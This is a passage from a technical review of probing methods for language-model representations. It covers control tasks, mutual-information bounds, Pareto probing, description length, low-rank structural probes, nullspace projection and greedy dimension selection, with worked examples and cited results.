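H(T) is the uncertainty about a word's tag before one sees the hidden state, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. Nobody can compute H(T|R) directly, but any probe gives an upper bound on it. A probe's cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability it assigns to the correct tag, and over all text this cannot be lower than H(T|R). Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the tag and the hidden state. For English parts of speech, H(T) is 3.61 bits, and the best probe on a multilingual version of BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. BERT's hidden states thus carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag, or 94% of H(T).

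A better probe gives a tighter bound, so restricting a probe to rank 10 means underestimating the quantity of interest. On this view, it also makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe learned the task. No probe can learn to predict tags from vectors that carry no information about them, so its success shows that the information is there.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues also dispute the value of selectivity itself. Remembering words is part of knowing a language, so they see no reason to prefer probes that are bad at it. They consider control tasks unlike language, because every word has exactly one label, and a lookup table without any trained weights solves such a task as well as anything can. They also point out that the MLP which mistook "Systems" for a plural proper noun made fewer errors overall than the linear probe, so choosing the linear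 probe to avoid that one misleading error means accepting more errors elsewhere. For example, the MLP was much better at recognising "rental" in "rental equipment" as an adjective.

But this argument makes probing pointless, as its proponents acknowledge. They assume that hidden states lose no information about the sentence, and so contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then measure a fact about English and reveal nothing about BERT.

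They suggest measuring information relative to a baseline instead. A control function c replaces each hidden state with a vector that depends only on the word, such as its fastText word vector. The gain is I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)), the extra information that comes from context. In theory it can't be negative, because the hidden state determines the word.

For each estimate, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues trained 50 deep MLPs and kept the best. For parts of speech, BERT had a positive gain over fastText in five of eleven languages. The largest gain was 8.8% of H(T), the entropy of the labels, in Korean, and the gain in English was 4.4%. In the other six languages the gain was zero or negative, down to −4.2% in Turkish. For naming the grammatical relation between two words, all the gains were positive, from 1.2% in Turkish to 12.2% in English.

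The negative gains count against unrestricted probes because they mean that even the best of 50 large probes failed to extract information that the hidden states must contain. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues attribute this to limited training data. They concede that representations may differ in how easily a probe can extract information from them, but leave it to others to define ease of extraction. If the estimates depend on ease of extraction, however, an unrestricted probe also measures it, without letting researchers control what counts as easy.

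Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, rearrange the same quantities to defend the original distinction:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q)

The last term measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities q are from the true ones p. A low cross-entropy can come from an informative representation or from a probe whose predictions are close to the truth. On any one layer, I(T;R) is the same for every probe, so a rank-10 probe and an MLP can differ in cross-entropy only through the last term. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues treat that term as estimation error and want it as small as possible. For Hewitt and Liang, a probe may have made it small by learning the task itself. The equation is compatible with both readings. The right one depends on whether the experimenter wants to know how much information a layer contains or whether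 a simple function can extract it, and only the first question calls for the largest probe.

Zhu and Rudzicz also argue, on weaker evidence, that control tasks and control functions are practically equivalent criteria for choosing a probe. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They consider this high because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one criterion gives correlations that are just as low. With correlations this low, though, the criteria will often favour different probes. Their derivation also assumes that the random labels are independent of the hidden states, but a probe got 71% of ELMo's random tags right on held-out text, which would be impossible if they were independent.

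Researchers who want to know where a property is encoded have another reason not to choose probes by performance alone. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) evaluates its probes by their estimates of mutual information, but acknowledges a mismatch between this criterion and its aim of identifying which parts of a representation encode a property.

### Accuracy against complexity

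In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) gave up the rule that the best-performing probe is always the right one, which several of them had helped to propose. They argued that pursuing either accuracy or simplicity alone leads to absurd results. They trained many probes and reported how accuracy changed with complexity, instead of limiting complexity in advance.

For linear probes, they measure complexity by rank or by the nuclear norm. A matrix stretches its inputs by different factors along a set of perpendicular directions, and these factors are its singular values σᵢ. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, while the nuclear norm is their sum:

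‖W‖∗ = σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …

A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0 has rank 2 and nuclear norm 4. One with singular values 3, 0.1 and 0.1 has rank 3 but nuclear norm 3.2, so one probe can be simpler than another by rank but more complex by nuclear norm.

The nuclear norm is useful because the rank changes in whole steps, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow. To penalise complexity during training, one minimises

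−Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖∗

Here tᵢ is the label for hidden state hᵢ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes small singular values to zero, as L1 does with small individual weights. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues note that the penalty makes some matrices less likely without ruling any out, whereas a rank limit reduces the capacity of the probe family.

A probe lies on the Pareto front if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Suppose four probes have complexities of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a scale that ends at 10, and accuracies of 80%, 90%, 88% and 95%. The third is not on the front, because the second is simpler and more accurate. The Pareto hypervolume summarizes the front as a single number, the area beneath it. With complexity divided by its maximum, the area in this example is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.71. A representation has a large hypervolume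 if even simple probes do well on it.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues trained 50 linear probes with the nuclear-norm penalty and 50 with a rank limit for every combination of language, representation and task. The table gives the hypervolumes for parts of speech.

| Language | BERT, by rank | fastText, by rank | BERT, by nuclear norm | fastText, by nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
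| English | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Finnish | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Marathi | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

BERT leads in four languages by rank but in only two by nuclear norm, so whether it leads in Basque and Finnish depends on the measure. Part of the reason may be that the nuclear norm depends on scale. If every activation doubles, a probe can halve its weights and give the same output with half the nuclear norm, while its rank stays the same. A difference in nuclear norm between two representations may therefore reflect the size of their activations.

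When Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues allowed probes only very small nuclear norms, the best representation in every language was the one-hot encoding, which gives each word its own vector. They take this as proof that one can't judge representations by the simplest probes alone. Their explanation is that a word's identity is the most useful single clue to its part of speech, and a very simple probe can use little else.

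However, their set-up exaggerates the effect. They kept the vectors of the other representations fixed but trained the one-hot vectors together with the probe, and they penalized only W. Training could therefore enlarge those vectors and keep W small. The trained vectors also store information about individual words, which is not included in the nuclear norm or rank of W.

They also concluded that tagging words is too easy to show what a contextual model has learned, since a lookup table alone got between 72% and 87% of the tags right in their five languages. They therefore turned to dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find the head of every word in a sentence. They trained MLPs for this task and measured the complexity of each design by training it on shuffled labels and recording its accuracy on that training data. A control task instead gives every occurrence of a word the same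 label and tests the probe on held-out text.

On parsing, the hypervolume for English was 0.57 with BERT and 0.40 with fastText. BERT also led in Finnish (0.51 against 0.38), Basque (0.45 against 0.35) and Turkish (0.39 against 0.35). The only exception was Marathi, where the training text has about 3,000 words and fastText was slightly ahead. This also qualifies the rank-limit result on ELMo. Reducing the rank to 10 lowered the score by just 0.2 points, but on a task where the word alone is usually enough to predict the answer.

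Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues restricted the classifier on top of the model, but researchers can also look for the property in the model's own weights. Cao, Sanh and Rush did this with a probe that learns which weights to switch off. Belinkov reports that it achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and complexity than a nonlinear probe.

### A price in bits

Voita and Titov combine accuracy and complexity in a single number, the description length. They imagine a sender who has the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible and can use a probe to compress them, but the receiver then needs the probe too. One way to account for this, the variational code, charges for the probe openly:

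L = KL(β‖α) − E Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The first term is the code length of the weights. α is a distribution over weights that the sender and receiver agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution after training. The code gets longer the further training has to move the weights and the more precisely it has to set them. The second term is the code length of the labels yᵢ given the hidden states xᵢ, averaged over weights θ drawn from β.

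The other method, the online code, never transmits the probe. The sender transmits a small part of the labels uncompressed, the sender and receiver train the same probe on them, and the sender uses that probe to compress the next part. They repeat this with more and more data, so the total code length is low if the probe learns from few examples.

On the first layer of ELMo, the variational code took 85 kilobits for the real part-of-speech tags and 470 for the random tags, and the online code took 96 and 515. The accuracies of the same MLP-2 design were much closer, at 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the random ones. On ELMo's input vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but the variational code was still shorter for the real tags. Training with the variational code also removes units that the probe doesn't need. A probe that started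 with two hidden layers, with 1,000 units in each, kept 55 and 35 for the real tags and 272 and 260 for the random tags.

These results support Hewitt and Liang's view that real tags need a smaller probe than random ones, and nobody had to pick the size by hand. However, the measured size depends on the distribution α, and Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues object that someone could choose α to favour certain probes, whether or not those probes match our intuitions about simplicity.

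### What accuracy on random labels measures

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that the score on a control task doesn't depend on the probe alone, although Hewitt and Liang's description of control tasks as tasks that only the probe itself can learn suggests that it does. They compared a linear probe, an MLP probe and a prompting method for reading parts of speech from GPT-2. For the prompting method, they placed 200 trainable vectors before the sentence and trained them until the fixed model produced the right tag as its next token. They then repeated everything on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

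| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Prompting looks like the worst method by selectivity, with 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. The test on GPT-2 with random weights suggests the opposite, because prompting did hardly better there on real tags than always guessing the most common one (12.6%), so it seems to learn little by itself. Li and colleagues resolve the contradiction with the last column, which shows that all three methods did much worse on random tags when GPT-2 had random weights. Accuracy on a control task must therefore depend on the representation as well as on the probe.

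This makes sense, because a probe can use a stored tag only if it recognises the word, and some layers make words easier to recognise than others. Hewitt and Liang had already seen this in ELMo. The same linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right on the first layer and 65.2% on the second (calculated as real accuracy minus selectivity). On a version with an untrained LSTM, it got 75.7%. Random weights thus made memorising easier in ELMo and harder in GPT-2, probably because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and left only the layers above them untrained, while Li and colleagues reset the whole of GPT-2.

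Selectivity is a poor guide to which layer represents a property better. ELMo's second layer is more selective than the first (31.4 against 26.0), but slightly less accurate on real tags (96.6% against 97.2%). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer may rely more on word identity, which is plausible. But the second layer's whole advantage in selectivity comes from its lower score on random tags, so it doesn't show that this layer represents parts of speech any better. The first layer does better on description length, with 85 kilobits against 103.

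The objection does not affect comparisons between probes on the same layer and task. The unrestricted and rank-10 probes used the same hidden states, so the drop from 71.2% to 64.0% must come from the rank limit. The 64.0% figure would probably be different on another layer. In GPT-2, the linear probe used only the last layer while the MLP used a learned mixture of all layers, so some of the 21-point difference between them on random tags may be due to the layers.

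Simple probes are not always more selective than complex ones, even on a single layer. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2022), in *Do Transformers Encode a Foundational Ontology?*, tested whether BERT and its variant RoBERTa encode six very general categories, such as "biological object" and "cognitive event". They trained 50 probes of each type per model, varying the nuclear norm of the linear probes and the hidden size of the MLPs, and reported the most selective probe. For the large version of RoBERTa, the linear probe reached 40% accuracy and 20 points of selectivity, while the MLP reached 57% and 30 points.

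The implied accuracies on random labels are 20% and 27%, not far above the 17% expected from guessing. The data set has only 2,760 examples, each from a different sentence, so few words appear often enough for a probe to memorise them. Memorisation can therefore explain at most part of the MLP's 17-point lead. The rest may come from information that RoBERTa stores in a nonlinear form or from categories that the MLP built itself, and selectivity does not distinguish between these explanations.

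## Low-rank projections: how many dimensions a property needs

Hewitt and Liang limited a probe's rank to reduce its capacity. Other researchers raise the rank until accuracy stops improving and take that rank as the number of dimensions a property needs.

### Parse trees as distances

A dependency tree links every word in a sentence, except the main one, to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns attach to the verb, so each is one link from "chase" and two links from the other noun. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether a linear transformation of the hidden states reproduces these distances.

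Their probe is a matrix B with k rows and one column per coordinate of the hidden state, so its rank is at most k. It predicts the distance between words i and j as

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training minimises the absolute difference between this number and the true tree distance, averaged over all pairs of words in a sentence.

Because the length is squared, a tree can fit exactly. If "chase" is at (0, 0), "dogs" at (1, 0) and "cats" at (0, 1), the squared distances are 1, 1 and 2, which match the distances in the tree. One dimension is not enough, because two points on a line that are each 1 away from "chase" have a squared distance of either 0 or 4. Any tree can be fitted this way by giving each link its own perpendicular direction. A sentence of n words has n − 1 links, and an exact fit needs n − 1 dimensions.

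Hewitt and Manning recover a tree from the predicted distances by connecting all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance. The table gives the percentage of correct links on the Penn Treebank, ignoring direction, and the rank correlation between true and predicted distances.

| Representation | Correct links | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next (no probe) | 48.9 | 0.58 |
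| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| ELMo's word vectors plus an untrained LSTM | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

In these experiments B was a square matrix, with over a million weights for ELMo. The probe still did much worse on the untrained LSTM than on the trained one, which has the same number of coordinates. Hewitt and Manning conclude that their probe cannot simply learn to parse from any informative representation. The comparison does not rule out that the probe built part of the tree from simpler features that only a trained layer provides, such as a marker for the subject of a verb.

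Hewitt and Manning then varied the rank k and found that accuracy stopped rising at 64 or 128 in all three models, although hidden states have 768 coordinates in BERT-base and 1,024 in the other two. They call the required rank surprisingly low and leave open why it is about the same in all three models. Using 64 dimensions has since become a convention. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) does so for every layer without repeating the search.

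A plateau near 64 dimensions could reflect the size of English parse trees as much as the way a model stores them. The correlations cover sentences of 5 to 50 words, and an exact fit for a 50-word sentence needs 49 dimensions in any model. The probe only approximates the distances, so it may need fewer. A 64-dimensional probe also still has a large capacity, since B has 64 rows and 1,024 columns, or 65,536 weights.

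### Who chooses the subspace

The rows of B span a subspace of the hidden states, which *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) calls the "syntactic subspace". Training fits this subspace to the parse trees. Similarly, training a rank-10 probe for parts of speech uses the labels to set both the ten directions and how the probe uses them. Because the directions can be fitted to the labels, even a rank-1 probe can, in principle, memorise random tags for 1,024 words.

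Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses directions without using labels. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to the earlier ones. A probe for 45 tags trained on the first ten components of ELMo's hidden states has 450 weights, while a learned rank-10 probe has 10,590 degrees of freedom. For any single tag, the PCA probe can fit arbitrary yes/no labels to 11 points in general position, and the learned probe can do so for 1,025.

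Selecting a subset of neurons is also a projection, onto some of the coordinate axes. It allows fewer choices than a learned subspace, but experimenters usually use labels to pick the neurons, as Dalvi and colleagues did when they ranked neurons by probe weights. Of the three methods, only PCA normally chooses the subspace without labels, though picking neurons at random would also avoid using them.

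However, PCA may discard the property. In the invented activations with four coordinates, the variance is about 2.7 for tense and 36 for the kind of sentence, so the first principal component encodes the kind of sentence. All three tenses have the same two values on that component, so a probe restricted to it can only guess the tense. A learned rank-1 probe gets every tense right.

How much it helps to choose a projection with labels depends on the property. Language identity lies largely in high-variance directions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar et al., 2026) measured how much of the difference between a maths problem's activations in two languages falls within ten directions. In two of its four models, ten principal components captured slightly more (26.5% and 34.6%) than ten directions calculated from each language's average activation (24.0% and 32.8%). For answer correctness,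 however, *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu et al., 2026) found that projections chosen with labels beat label-free ones in all eleven of its models.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Most of its probe directions had tens of times the variance of a random direction, but in a pretrained Mamba, a recurrent language model, the direction for parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones) had on average no more variance than a random one. PCA would probably have discarded it. The training procedure may explain part of this, since Jiang rescaled all coordinates to equal variance before fitting the probe, and undoing the rescaling gives extra weight to coordinates that hardly vary.

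### At most K − 1 directions

A linear probe has limited rank even without an added restriction. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) proves that a linear probe for K classes reads at most K − 1 directions.

Class j has the logit wⱼ·h + bⱼ, and the probe predicts the class with the highest logit, so only differences between logits matter. The difference between the weights of any two classes is

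wⱼ − wₖ = (wⱼ − w_K) − (wₖ − w_K)

All such differences therefore lie in the subspace spanned by the K − 1 vectors w₁ − w_K, …, w_{K−1} − w_K. The part of h perpendicular to this subspace adds the same amount to every logit, so deleting it changes neither the predicted class nor the softmax probabilities.

With two classes, a probe uses only one direction, so finding that rank 1 suffices for a yes/no property is uninformative. With 45 parts of speech, a rank limit restricts the probe only if it is below 44, so Hewitt and Liang's limit of 10 was a real restriction. The structural probe has no such threshold because it predicts distances instead of classes.

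### Correctness in two to eight dimensions

The bound affects how to interpret the experiments of Cho and colleagues. They ran models of 124 million to 14 billion parameters on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, each paired with a correct or an incorrect answer, and took the hidden state at the last token. The score was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

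Cho and colleagues chose a subspace using partial least squares (PLS), which finds the directions with the highest covariance with the labels. One direction gave an AUC between 0.72 and 0.93, depending on the model. Each model did best with between two and eight directions, which raised its AUC by 0.02 to 0.07. Adding more directions lowered the AUC. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32. They conclude that the signal for correctness has two to eight dimensions. They argue that if it were spread over many directions, adding more would at worst make no difference.

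But correctness has two classes, so a linear probe inside an eight-dimensional subspace still reads a single direction. The first PLS direction is the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers. Adding more directions lets the probe use a different direction from this one, for instance to cancel noise that affects both classes. The number of PLS directions therefore controls how closely the probe can fit its training labels, and a decline in performance beyond eight looks like overfitting. Cho and colleagues also describe the probe as using a fixed number of labels to fit noise. Their GPT-2 results support this interpretation, because a probe on the whole hidden state with an L2 penalty reached 0.80, higher than a probe on any PLS subspace.

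Cho and colleagues also intervened on the models, and they say which interventions bear on rank. In Qwen2-7B, adding the probe's direction to the hidden states during generation, at strengths from −5 to 5, changed the error rate by 9.1 percentage points, while random directions hardly changed it. This shows that one direction has an effect, but not how many others do. In five models, an algorithm that searches for the most damaging direction to erase reduced detection to chance. This result doesn't limit how many dimensions the property needs either, because erasing one well-chosen direction is in theory enough to hide any two-class property from linear probes.

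This leaves distributed alignment search as the only test of rank. It learns k directions such that swapping the components along them between the activations for a correct and an incorrect answer flips the predicted correctness. Cho and colleagues varied k from 1 to 32 in five models, and the best values lay between 1 and 5. They infer that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect in these models, at the layers they tested. But the AUCs at the best values were only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than at k = 32. This shows which k works best for this search and this amount of data, but it doesn't establish an upper bound on how many dimensions the model uses.

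### Effective rank and harmfulness

Trained matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so researchers often report an effective rank, which discounts small ones. Hoang and colleagues divide each singular value by their sum to get shares pₖ, and define the effective rank as exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ). *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the smallest number of singular values whose squares make up at least a share τ of the sum of all the squares. A matrix with singular values 3 and 1 has an effective rank of about 1.75 by the first definition. By the second, its effective rank is 1 at τ = 0.90 and 2 at τ = 0.95.

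The choice of matrix also matters. Hoang and colleagues apply their formula to the activations of all tokens in a text, and one can infer little from the result about what a probe can read. They trained probes to find which of 11 positions in a list contained the answer to a query. At the last layer, the probe reached 55.1% accuracy in a recurrent model and 90.8% in a version with added attention layers, although effective rank had fallen to about a tenth of its peak in both models. A probe needs at most ten directions to distinguish 11 positions, so it can do well even if the activations as a whole vary in few directions.

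Shah and colleagues trained 55 yes/no probes on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each for a different kind of harmful request, such as employment scams or weapons. Each probe reads one direction, so together they could span up to 55 dimensions. With τ = 0.95, the matrix of their weight vectors had an effective rank of 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. Shah and colleagues conclude that harmfulness occupies a strikingly low-rank subspace.

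A 95% share of the squared length can still leave each weight vector with a separate component about 22% as long as the whole vector. The training data are also a problem. Each probe learned from ten harmful prompts of its kind and ten safe prompts from Alpaca, a general data set of instructions. If all the probes used the same ten safe prompts, their weights would also share whatever set those prompts apart in style or length. Some results are consistent with this. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out prompts, but combining them into one classifier gave only 65% on other data sets. The words that most strongly triggered the employment-scam probe at one layer included "say", "top" and "stopped".

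### Removing a direction and refitting

If a property existed only in the subspace that a probe found, deleting this subspace would leave nothing for another probe to find. To test this for one direction, the experimenter scales the probe's weight vector to length 1, calls it ŵ, and removes it from every activation:

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

She then trains a new probe on h′. Jiang uses a two-coordinate example to show why the new probe may succeed. Suppose a model stores the value y in both coordinates, so h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate.

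Jiang ran the test on five kinds of small network, including transformers, Mamba and LSTMs, each with four layers of 128 coordinates. The networks learned to track parity, the depth of nested brackets, or the result of successive rearrangements of three objects (S₃). In 58 of 60 trained networks, the refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy also returned after Jiang removed all K − 1 directions that the original probe had used.

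Iterative nullspace projection removes a probe's direction, fits a new probe, and repeats until no probe beats chance. Jiang removed at most 100 of the 128 directions, and at least some networks reached this limit in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and architecture. The table shows five of these combinations, with accuracies in per cent.

| Task and network | Directions removed (mean) | Accuracy of a new probe | Guessing |
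|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7 | 50.0 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 85.9 | 50.0 |
| S₃, Mamba-2 | 77 | 18.4 | 16.7 |
| S₃, LSTM | 100 | 56.1 | 16.7 |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 100 | 31.4 | 9.1 |

In the LSTMs, the last 28 dimensions were still enough to predict parity with 86% accuracy.

The number of removed directions measures dimension no better than the rank of the first probe does. Parity has two classes, and removing the direction of the difference between their average activations makes the averages equal. A logistic regression on the same data then does best with all its weights at zero, so removing one direction would have been enough. In the example with h = (y, y), that direction is (1, 1), and removing it leaves nothing. Iterative projection needed at least 66 directions because it removes whichever direction each new probe uses.

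The test also affects how to interpret causal experiments. On parity and S₃, removing a single probe direction from the running network reduced its above-chance accuracy by less than 5%, but removing the larger subspace reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations. Removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 4%. The single-direction result alone might therefore suggest that the network doesn't use the property.

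Punglia and colleagues found similar redundancy in models with seven to nine billion parameters. They probed for which of 11 languages a maths problem was in, a task for which a linear probe reads at most ten directions. They varied how many directions they removed, from 1 to 100, and left the probe unrestricted. After they removed ten directions based on the average activation for each language, the original probe's accuracy fell from 100% to between 24% and 36% in three models, and to 95% in the fourth. Refitted probes stayed above 99.7% in every condition, even after 100 directions were removed. The redundancy is unsurprising, because most words in a prompt indicate its language.

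Shah and colleagues, too, removed each harmfulness direction and fitted new probes, which were again highly accurate. Because the new probes were linear, their accuracy is evidence of further linear information, although Shah and colleagues suggest that the subconcepts may be represented nonlinearly. The new probes' weight vectors again had an effective rank of 1, now at τ = 0.84. Llama therefore has at least two nearly one-dimensional "harmfulness subspaces", roughly perpendicular to each other.

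The direction can also depend on the data set. Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other sets of questions. On a fourth set, HaluEval, the same probes scored below chance, while a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The directions for TruthfulQA and HaluEval were almost perpendicular (absolute cosine 0.08). A small subspace for correctness on one data set may therefore depend largely on how that data set presents correct and incorrect answers.

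When accuracy stops rising at rank r, some subspace of r dimensions is enough to predict those labels on that data. This is informative about the representation if r is well below K − 1. If ten directions are enough for 45 parts of speech, for example, the tags share directions instead of each having its own. But r is only an upper bound on how many directions a probe needs, and other subspaces may work equally well. A small r also doesn't show that the model formed the concept, because a single learned direction can add up simpler features from the whole hidden state. Fixing the subspace by PCA makes it much harder for the probe to combine features this way, but the probe may then fail only because the property has low variance.

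## Choosing dimensions by how well they predict, 2020–2022

Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons by the weights of one probe trained on all of them. A more direct way to judge a group of neurons is to measure how well a probe predicts the property from that group alone. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) used this measure to search for the best subset of dimensions. In their experiments, a neuron is one coordinate of a hidden state or word vector. They call such work intrinsic probing because it studies how a representation encodes a property, while extrinsic probing tests only whether a probe can extract it.

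### The cost of the search

The aim is to find the subset C, with at most k dimensions, that maximises the log-likelihood of held-out labels:

Σₙ log p(vₙ | h_C,ₙ)

Here vₙ is the correct value for word n, such as "singular" or "plural", and h_C,ₙ is the word's hidden state with only the coordinates in C. The cross-entropy is the negative of this sum, averaged over words.

A BERT hidden state has 768 dimensions and therefore about 10⁷⁹ subsets of size 50, which is too many to try. A greedy search adds one dimension at a time, choosing the one that raises the log-likelihood most. If each subset needs its own probe, the first choice takes 768 probes, the second 767 and the fiftieth 719, for a total of 37,175. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues give an approximate figure of 38,400 (50 × 768) for one property in one language.

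A greedy search can also miss neurons that are useful only together. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d a disturbance. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ gives exactly s. But if d is large, x₁ alone predicts poorly and x₂ alone does not predict at all, so a greedy search may miss both. Still, in simulations with heavily correlated inputs, *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (2016) found signs that greedy selection's performance degrades less sharply than that of an L1 penalty.

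### One Gaussian per value

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid the retraining by fitting a single model from which they can derive a probe for any subset. For each value v of a property, they fit a multivariate Gaussian distribution, with mean μ_v and covariance matrix Σ_v, to the hidden states of all words with that value. Bayes' rule then turns these distributions into a probe:

p(v | h) = p(v) N(h; μ_v, Σ_v) / Σ_u p(u) N(h; μ_u, Σ_u)

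N is the Gaussian density, p(v) is how common the value v is, and the sum in the denominator runs over all values u. Deleting a coordinate's entry from every mean and its row and column from every covariance matrix leaves the Gaussian distribution of the other coordinates, so the greedy search can compare thousands of subsets after one round of fitting.

Each value has its own covariance matrix, so the boundaries between values can be curves such as ellipses and parabolas. For BERT, the full model has 296,064 parameters per value. When there are fewer words than coordinates, the data alone do not determine a usable covariance matrix, so Torroba Hennigen and colleagues add a prior that pulls the covariances between different coordinates towards zero.

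### A greedy step on two correlated neurons

An example from brain imaging shows how this search differs from ranking neurons by weight. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses two measurement channels and two experimental conditions. Here, the channels are replaced by neurons x₁ and x₂, and the conditions by past and present tense, which are equally common. The mean activations are (1.5, 0) for past-tense verbs and (−1.5, 0) for present-tense verbs. In both groups, x₁ has variance 1.02, x₂ has variance 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30.

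In the first greedy step, the experimenter compares the two one-neuron probes. Keeping only x₁ leaves two Gaussians centred on 1.5 and −1.5, so a verb with x₁ = 1 has a 95% probability of being in the past tense. Keeping only x₂ leaves two identical Gaussians, so the probability is always 50%. The table gives each probe's expected performance, calculated from these distributions.

| Neurons | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (bits) |
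|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 93% | 0.25 |
| x₂ | 50% | 1.00 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 99% | 0.04 |

The greedy search therefore picks x₁ first. But the best linear probe on both neurons has the logit 7.1x₁ + 14.3x₂ for past versus present, so ranking by weight puts x₂ first, even though a probe restricted to x₂ does no better than chance.

The large weight on x₂ cancels noise. Within each tense, x₂ tends to be low when x₁ is high, so adding 2x₂ to x₁ reduces the variance from 1.02 to 0.42 and leaves the distance between the means unchanged. The weight is also large because x₂ varies little. If the experimenter rescaled both neurons to a variance of 1 before training, the weights would be 12.9 on x₁ and 5.5 on x₂, and x₁ would rank first. Weights depend on correlations between neurons, on the neurons' variances and on the penalty used in training. For such reasons, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspect that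 selecting neurons by performance is more robust than selecting them by weight.

Even when neurons are selected by performance, a selected neuron may help the probe without encoding the property itself. In its second step, the greedy search adds x₂ because doing so lowers the cross-entropy from 0.25 to 0.04 bits, even though x₂ has the same distribution for both tenses.

### Ten dimensions in fastText, 35 in BERT

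Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the Gaussian probe to 36 languages, using sentences from the Universal Dependencies treebanks. They covered 14 grammatical attributes, including number, case, gender, tense and mood. No language had all 14; English contributed only number and tense, and Czech contributed ten. They compared the last layer of multilingual BERT with fastText word vectors, which have 300 dimensions, and selected 50 dimensions for each combination of language and attribute.

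Their main measure was normalised mutual information, the estimated information about an attribute divided by the attribute's entropy. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that predicts no better than the frequencies of the values alone. Accuracy can mislead. In Latin, the probe's accuracy averaged slightly over 65%, but always guessing the most common value gives the same score, and the normalised mutual information was roughly zero.

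With two dimensions, fastText averaged 0.306, about twice BERT's average. With 50 dimensions, its lead shrank to 0.053. Indic languages were the exception, with BERT ahead at two dimensions. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues conclude that about 10 dimensions are enough for an attribute in fastText and about 35 in BERT, with little improvement beyond that. In English, two BERT neurons largely separate past from present tense.

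They describe fastText as more "focal" and BERT as more "dispersed". This is true of the absolute numbers, but as shares of the whole vector, fastText's 10 out of 300 coordinates (3.3%) and BERT's 35 out of 768 (4.6%) are not very different. BERT's count may also depend partly on the choice of axes.

### What the Gaussian assumption costs

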